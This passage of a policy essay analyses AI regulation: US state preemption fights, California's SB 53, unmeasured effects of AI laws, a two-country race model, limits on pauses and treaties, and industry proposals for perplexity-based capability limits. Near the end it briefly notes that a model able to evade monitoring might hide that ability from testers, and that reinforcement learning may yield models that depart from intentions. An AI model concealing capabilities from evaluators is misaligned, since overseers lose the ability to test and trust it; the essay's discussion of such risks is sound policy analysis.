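Gradualists can fairly say that Canada escaped a vague statute, and the government's late amendments suggest that the critics were right about the first draft. But Canada spent most of the time on procedure and party politics, and hardly any on gathering evidence about AI. Its experience therefore poorly fits the theory of option value, which assumes that a government learns while it waits.

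### Attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not follow 50 different sets of rules. Republican governors objected, as did child-safety groups and musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Cruz and others who wanted the moratorium voted to remove it once they had lost, so the margin overstates how much senators agreed.

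In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

The latest attempt offers a federal framework in exchange for overriding state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the draft in June 2026 but have not formally introduced it. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It could also conflict with some of the testing and control rules California is considering, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue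 Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks they could lead to a federal standard.

The shorter period matters because the ten-year moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI until 2035, while a three-year override passed in June 2026 would have let California act again in mid-2029. Three years is still a long time in AI, and the harm from an override depends on how good the federal rules are. If Congress had copied SB 53 in June and overridden the states, the gap in that law would have become national a month before the Hugging Face attack, and only Congress could have fixed it.

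The complaint about 50 sets of rules is reasonable for AI laws as a whole, since states also regulate AI in hiring and insurance, and chatbots for children. It is much weaker for the laws on advanced models, because only three states have them and New York rewrote its own to match. Some opponents of SB 1047 also wanted a federal law instead, but two years later Congress has not passed one. Representative Ro Khanna, who signed the 2024 letter, still prefers a federal law and does not regret opposing the bill.

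### What anyone has measured

Both sides make claims about what these laws cost and achieve, but hardly any of the claims rest on measurement. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites the usual European figure for compliance costs, a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That estimate is a forecast, because the duties it covers do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. No comparable official figure exists for SB 53.

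Disclosure has a slightly better record. The leading developers have published the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and outsiders have begun to use them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied this, but the group could make the accusation only because the framework was public. Developers send their quarterly assessments of internal risk to the state in confidence, however. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

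There is no public count of incident reports either. California's first annual summary is not due until January 2027, and a low number in it could mean that the models are safe, that the definition of an incident is too narrow, or that companies are not reporting. A higher number after AB 1 would be just as hard to interpret, because the bill would widen that definition.

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, that is 0.01 percent. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, or $300 million for the same company, but it gained that power only four months ago. California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and the FTC is relying on consumer protection law much older than any AI statute.

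Nobody has measured whether any of these laws has made a catastrophe less likely. This is the effect that matters most, but it may never be directly measurable. Researchers could instead study more observable effects, such as whether developers covered by a law test more thoroughly or fix reported faults sooner than they did before. That would require records from before and after the law, and most companies kept theirs private.

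### A small and tangled sample

Counting these laws as separate experiments would overstate the evidence. New York and Illinois borrowed from California, so the three state laws may fail for the same reason. The companies also operate in all these jurisdictions, so if OpenAI improves its testing next year, the cause could be SB 53, the EU's chapter on general-purpose models, the FTC, its insurers or embarrassment about Hugging Face.

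A few cases can still refute a sweeping claim. The Omnibus and New York's decision to rewrite its Act before it took effect are hard to reconcile with the claim that legislators can never correct an early AI law. Nor does waiting seem to produce a better law reliably, since SB 53 lacks audits and Canada has no such law at all. But nearly all the corrections so far have been easy, because legislators were postponing duties that had not started and reducing fines that nobody had paid. Gradualists fear that rules will be hard to change once auditors, lawyers and large firms have a stake in keeping them, and no AI law is old enough for that to have happened.

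The laws have also changed less uniformly than either side suggests. Before the summer of 2026, legislators mostly narrowed or postponed their AI laws, usually under pressure from industry. Since then, California has moved to tighten its own. Political pressure explains both changes at least as well as new knowledge does. That pressure could change direction again if a year passes without another incident, or if a state shuts down a model that hospitals depend on.

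## Can restraint hold between rivals, and is its enforcement safe?

A shutdown order from a Californian agency would not bind a developer in Shanghai. This hardly matters for duties such as incident reporting, because a country benefits from learning about its own accidents whatever its rivals do. A limit on how capable AI may become is harder to adopt alone, because a country that accepts it while a rival refuses may lose its lead without making anyone much safer. Advocates of pauses and bans therefore have to explain why rivals would keep to the same limit, and how to detect cheating without creating a new danger.

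### A race between two countries

Carlsmith offers a simple model in which two countries could each build superintelligence. Each thinks there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds first and a 60 percent chance if its rival does. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10 percent.

Carlsmith thinks many people may be too gloomy in calling this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If the rival is racing, a country has good reason to race too, because finishing first lowers the risk of extinction and lets it shape the world afterwards. But if the rival is going slowly, racing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and leading the world may not be worth the extra danger.

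The answer depends on how bad it would be to live in a world that the rival leads. Carlsmith gives no figure for this, so suppose extinction is worth 0, survival in a world your own country leads is worth 1, and survival in a world the rival leads is worth *v*. Suppose also that going slowly produces a world worth halfway between 1 and *v*, and that if both countries race, each is equally likely to finish first.

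| | Value to your country | If *v* = 0.5 | If *v* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 0.9 × (1 + *v*) / 2 | 0.675 | 0.473 |
| Only you race | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the rival races | 0.4 × *v* | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Both race | 0.25 + 0.2 × *v* | 0.35 | 0.26 |

When *v* is 0.5, a country does best to go slowly if its rival goes slowly, and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. When *v* is 0.05, racing is better whatever the rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold between the two games is *v* = 1/9. A government can therefore dislike its rival a great deal and still prefer mutual restraint, but a government that thinks life under the rival would be hardly better than extinction will want to race.

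The result also depends on how much researchers reduce the risk with the extra time. If *v* is 0.5 and going slowly only cuts the risk to 40 percent, each country does better by racing even when the other holds back. Going slowly would have to cut the risk below about 33 percent for a country to do better by holding back too.

### Why expectations matter

In a stag hunt, a country should go slowly only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The same assumptions determine how confident it must be.

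| Value of a world the rival leads (*v*) | Go slowly if the chance that the rival does so is above |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Never |
| 0.2 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 23% |

Predictions about a rival can then come true because people believe them. If American leaders announce that China will never slow down, Chinese leaders have less reason to expect American restraint, and both may race although both would have preferred not to. Carlsmith concludes that governments should signal their willingness to do their part while cooperation is still possible. Inspections also help. If inspectors caught cheating early enough to halve the loss from misplaced trust, the required confidence at *v* = 0.5 would fall from 46 to 30 percent.

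A race is easier to stop than this one if both countries would finish their systems, either system could cause extinction, and the failures are independent. Humanity's chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. At *v* = 0.5, racing against a racing rival is worth 0.15 and staying out is worth 0.2, so a country should go slowly whatever the other does.

Restraint is harder to secure when a leader thinks superintelligence carries almost no risk, because that leader will race regardless and has no reason to sign a treaty. Carlsmith points out that this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would welcome an enforceable agreement. Diplomats would need evidence of the danger that both governments accept, since offering better terms can't solve the problem. This is one more reason to publish the results of incident investigations.

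### How long a pause can last

Governments can find large data centres and count advanced chips, but they can't easily see a better training method. This limits how long a pause can work. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a leader stops and a hidden project keeps improving its methods, the project catches up after

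halving time × log₂(leader's computing ÷ hidden project's computing).

For a project with a tenth of the leader's computing to match the leader's current capability, the computing required must halve 3.3 times, which would take about 2.2 years. The 95 percent confidence interval for each halving is 5 to 14 months, which gives a range of about 1.4 to 3.9 years.

| Halving time | Project with 10% of the leader's computing | Project with 1% |
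|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |

The calculation assumes that the hidden project starts with methods as good as the leader's and never gets more chips. Each doubling of its hardware would save it eight months, while not knowing the leader's methods would slow it down. Catching up would not in itself cause a catastrophe, since the project would only have reached the level at which the leader chose to stop, but from then on the least accountable developer in the world would be in the lead.

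Progress may be faster now than the 2024 estimate implies. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks more efficient use of computing is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If the halving time had fallen to four months, the project with a tenth of the computing would need only 13 months. A pause would slow progress, because fewer people would work on better methods and they would have fewer chips for experiments.

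Carlsmith suggests that a treaty could lower its limits as methods improve, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller machines. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, then after 32 months one H100 chip could do the work of 16, the number at which monitoring starts in MIRI's draft treaty. Bostrom describes the extreme case, in which a pause lasts until people can build dangerous models on consumer hardware and nobody could govern them.

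Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. That would be long enough for most of the short pauses that are optimal in Bostrom's models, but not for the 30-year wait that might suit someone who cares only about civilisation's survival.

Doubts about how a pause will end could weaken even a short one. If each government expects the other to continue research in secret, it will want to do the same, and competition over algorithms will continue after competition in data centres has stopped. Governments that expect the agreement to collapse in four years may leave it in three, or never join. They have grounds for suspicion, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons.

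### Deciding when to resume

A pause is most useful if developers can continue once they have made their systems safe, but rivals would struggle to agree on who should judge whether they have. Within one country, companies can show their safety cases to a neutral regulator and still keep their secrets from one another. Carlsmith doubts that this would work between the United States and China. An international body would need to examine a developer's methods, and the American government would assume that any Chinese official on the staff might pass them to Beijing. Leaked methods could also reach hidden projects, which would shorten the pause.

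The countries could instead share their methods openly, but the leader would give up its lead. They could also stop without a procedure for resuming, which makes a permanent ban more likely. Carlsmith also mentions AI-assisted checks, though both sides would have to trust the AI.

Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is idle without learning how anyone trains a model. A halt may therefore be easier to verify between rivals than a licensing system, although licensing is the milder rule at home. Bostrom suggests a limited halt for a close race. The United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. A fixed end date would avoid the argument over safety cases, but development would resume on that date whether or not the problem was solved.

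### Surveillance and concentrated power

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would let companies keep selling access to existing models, and would exempt narrow systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years and a "more blunt intervention" was now necessary. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". Constantin (2026) reports the exchange in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*.

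Hodak's objection is weak for the first year or two of such a pause, because officials could watch the largest data centres without reading anyone's messages. The objection becomes much stronger as better methods allow small groups to train dangerous models. Carlsmith finds even monitoring computing at least somewhat frightening, and thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms would be much worse, even if AI helped to protect people's privacy. Officials enforcing an indefinite pause would eventually have to choose between intrusive surveillance and growing uncertainty about who was cheating.

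Carlsmith worries most about who would control AI under an international regime. A national regulator need not own what it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft built by several competing manufacturers. No such neutral authority exists above the great powers, so countries that wanted both to enforce a limit and to continue careful development might merge their work into one project, or rely on a single dominant state to police everyone else. Whoever ran that project or state would have the most powerful AI and the authority to forbid others from building it.

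National pauses also have dangers. Bostrom warns that a moratorium with an exemption for national security would push AI work from companies into the military. The public would know less about the work, developers might put more effort into destructive uses, and the people in charge might be less competent at making AI safe. The shift would also make an AI-assisted coup easier.

The usual reply is that a race also concentrates power, since one company or government may win it. Carlsmith accepts this and adds that a slower pace would give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances. He also suggests splitting oversight between several independent bodies, publishing what they do, and making their powers expire. These precautions are sensible, but the states strong enough to enforce the regime would also be best able to ignore them. How much of this danger a person should accept depends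 on how likely they think extinction is without a pause.

### Losing ground, moving abroad and catching up at once

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) both that developers must slow down and that declining to build AI could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The two claims are compatible if democracies slow down only as far as their lead or an agreement allows. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit that there may be a real trade-off here. Even a pause that halts AI development in every country can weaken the leader's position, because rivals have time to steal its methods or build up their industries. Carlsmith also does not accept that the danger of permanent authoritarian rule is too small to count.

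Bostrom lists several other ways a pause could go wrong between countries. Developers might move to states with weaker rules, or go underground. A campaign for a pause might persuade governments that AI is strategically vital, and so intensify the race it was meant to stop. Under a treaty, some countries might cheat, and others might start a conflict over suspected cheating they could not prove. These dangers vary with the kind of pause.

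| Kind of pause | What ends it | Main danger in Bostrom's account |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | It is too short, since leads now last only months |
| One government halts development | The government lifts the ban | Work moves into the military, or the ban outlasts its purpose |
| Many governments agree on a ban | The parties agree to end it, or it collapses | Strict enforcement could lead to global tyranny, while loose enforcement leaves AI to cheats and states that refuse to join |

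Bostrom finds the first kind relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. But it is the least useful in a close race, when people most want a pause.

Progress in hardware and algorithms during a pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capability when the pause ends. Suppose that nobody trains a larger model for five years, but the price of computing halves every two and a half years and algorithms improve at the 2024 rate. Computing would be four times cheaper, and developers would need about 180 times less of it for the same result. A company that resumed with its old budget could make a jump equivalent to using roughly 720 times as much computing, and society would have had no experience with the systems in between.

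Governments could reduce this jump by lifting the limit in stages and requiring developers to meet a standard before each new level. Carlsmith prefers this kind of regime to a single pause followed by an unrestricted race. Governments could also restrict research on chips and algorithms during the pause, as MIRI's draft treaty would. This would slow hidden projects and make the pause safer to end than one that covers only large training runs. But it would also be more dangerous to enforce, because it would require the sort of surveillance that Hodak fears.

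### The case for a treaty

Barnett and Scher (2025) answer such objections in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, by comparing a halt with the alternatives. They want countries to build, and later use, an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to jointly stop dangerous AI development. They rate four possible futures based on their own judgement.

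| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an off switch and then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

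The comparison is useful because people often weigh a treaty's dangers against an imagined world in which nothing else goes wrong. Barnett and Scher also concede that a halt could contribute to a lasting harmful regime, would be difficult to achieve and is not a complete strategy. But their ratings for a halt assume that it works. The table has no row for a treaty that collapses after three years, with secret programmes on both sides and a stock of unused progress, and someone deciding whether to campaign for a treaty must also consider that outcome.

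Mutual sabotage could restrain rivals without a treaty, because no country could safely get far ahead if others could damage its data centres. Barnett and Scher note that this requires an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep AI from terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to see and attack each project. Carlsmith thinks such a balance could arise without much coordination but looks dangerously unstable, since one country might develop a defence.

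Threats could also support an agreement. Carlsmith suggests that countries might deliberately build their approved data centres where others could destroy them if cooperation broke down. Each side would then have less to fear from the other's cheating, but a false alarm could start a war between nuclear powers. MIRI's draft treaty carries the same risk, because it allows military strikes as a last resort.

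### Promising not to exploit a lead

A country that leads in AI could reassure its rivals without slowing down. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince other states that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that China or Russia might start a preventive war if it believed, even mistakenly, that American AI would soon make its own nuclear weapons useless.

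A country's promise not to attack a rival would, on its own, be weak evidence of restraint. Patell and Guest argue that AI could make a country so powerful that penalties which look large today, such as a damaged reputation, would no longer deter it. They also argue that intentions change, because a new government may take office or an old one may grow more ambitious as its power grows. American voters might not even punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Measures that make an attack difficult or impossible would be more convincing, but some of them depend on technology that does not exist.

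Reassuring a rival is easier if it is unsure whether AI will give the United States the power to destroy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would attack if it saw more than a 20 percent chance that the United States would use AI to destroy it as a state. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI can provide such power, a 70 percent chance that the United States will get it, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it. The combined chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29 percent. If American reassurances cut the chance of use to 40 percent, the combined chance falls just below 20 percent and the rival does not attack. A rival that was certain AI could provide this power and that the United States would get it would still see a 40 percent chance, so the same reassurances would fail.

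Reassurance could also help with a pause, although Patell and Guest do not propose a pause. In the race between two countries, a believable promise raises *v*, the value of a world that the rival leads. When *v* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint falls from 84 percent to 23 percent. Both countries would have to make such promises, since an American pledge would not reduce American fears of China.

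### Where cooperation stands

Governments have been slow to agree on rules for military AI. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014, and more than a decade later they have not produced a binding treaty. The talks work by consensus, so a few states can block a treaty, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. An agreement on superintelligence between the United States and China could be faster, because it would not need the consent of every other government.

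Much of the recent pressure for limits has come from inside the industry. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz's (2026) *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* explains that these include giving outside evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

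Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed perplexity as a possible basis for limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight each time, its perplexity is 8. If the probability improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A developer would promise not to go below a certain score until people could understand and monitor its models well enough.

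Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, and said OpenAI's own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

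A limit on computing becomes looser as algorithms improve. A perplexity limit has one clear advantage here, because a perplexity score includes much of that improvement. Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December with the company's own results, but described three drawbacks.

- Perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. Kaplan's examples appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same result on the prediction measure, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit could have stopped the weaker model first.
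- Developers could change their training in ways that worsen the score without weakening the model.
- Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks of this kind contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to cheat on all of these at once. But a model that can evade monitoring might also hide that ability from testers, and nobody has yet said how to combine several measures into one limit.

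In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies set the pace at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit that holds everyone in place benefits whoever is ahead. Rival companies and governments will probably notice this and want outsiders to choose the limit and check the results.

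The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic also does not bind foreign developers. A hidden project would not publish its perplexity, so inspectors would still have to find its chips. But a shared measure could make a treaty easier to write, because two governments cannot promise to stop at the same point until they agree on how to recognise it.
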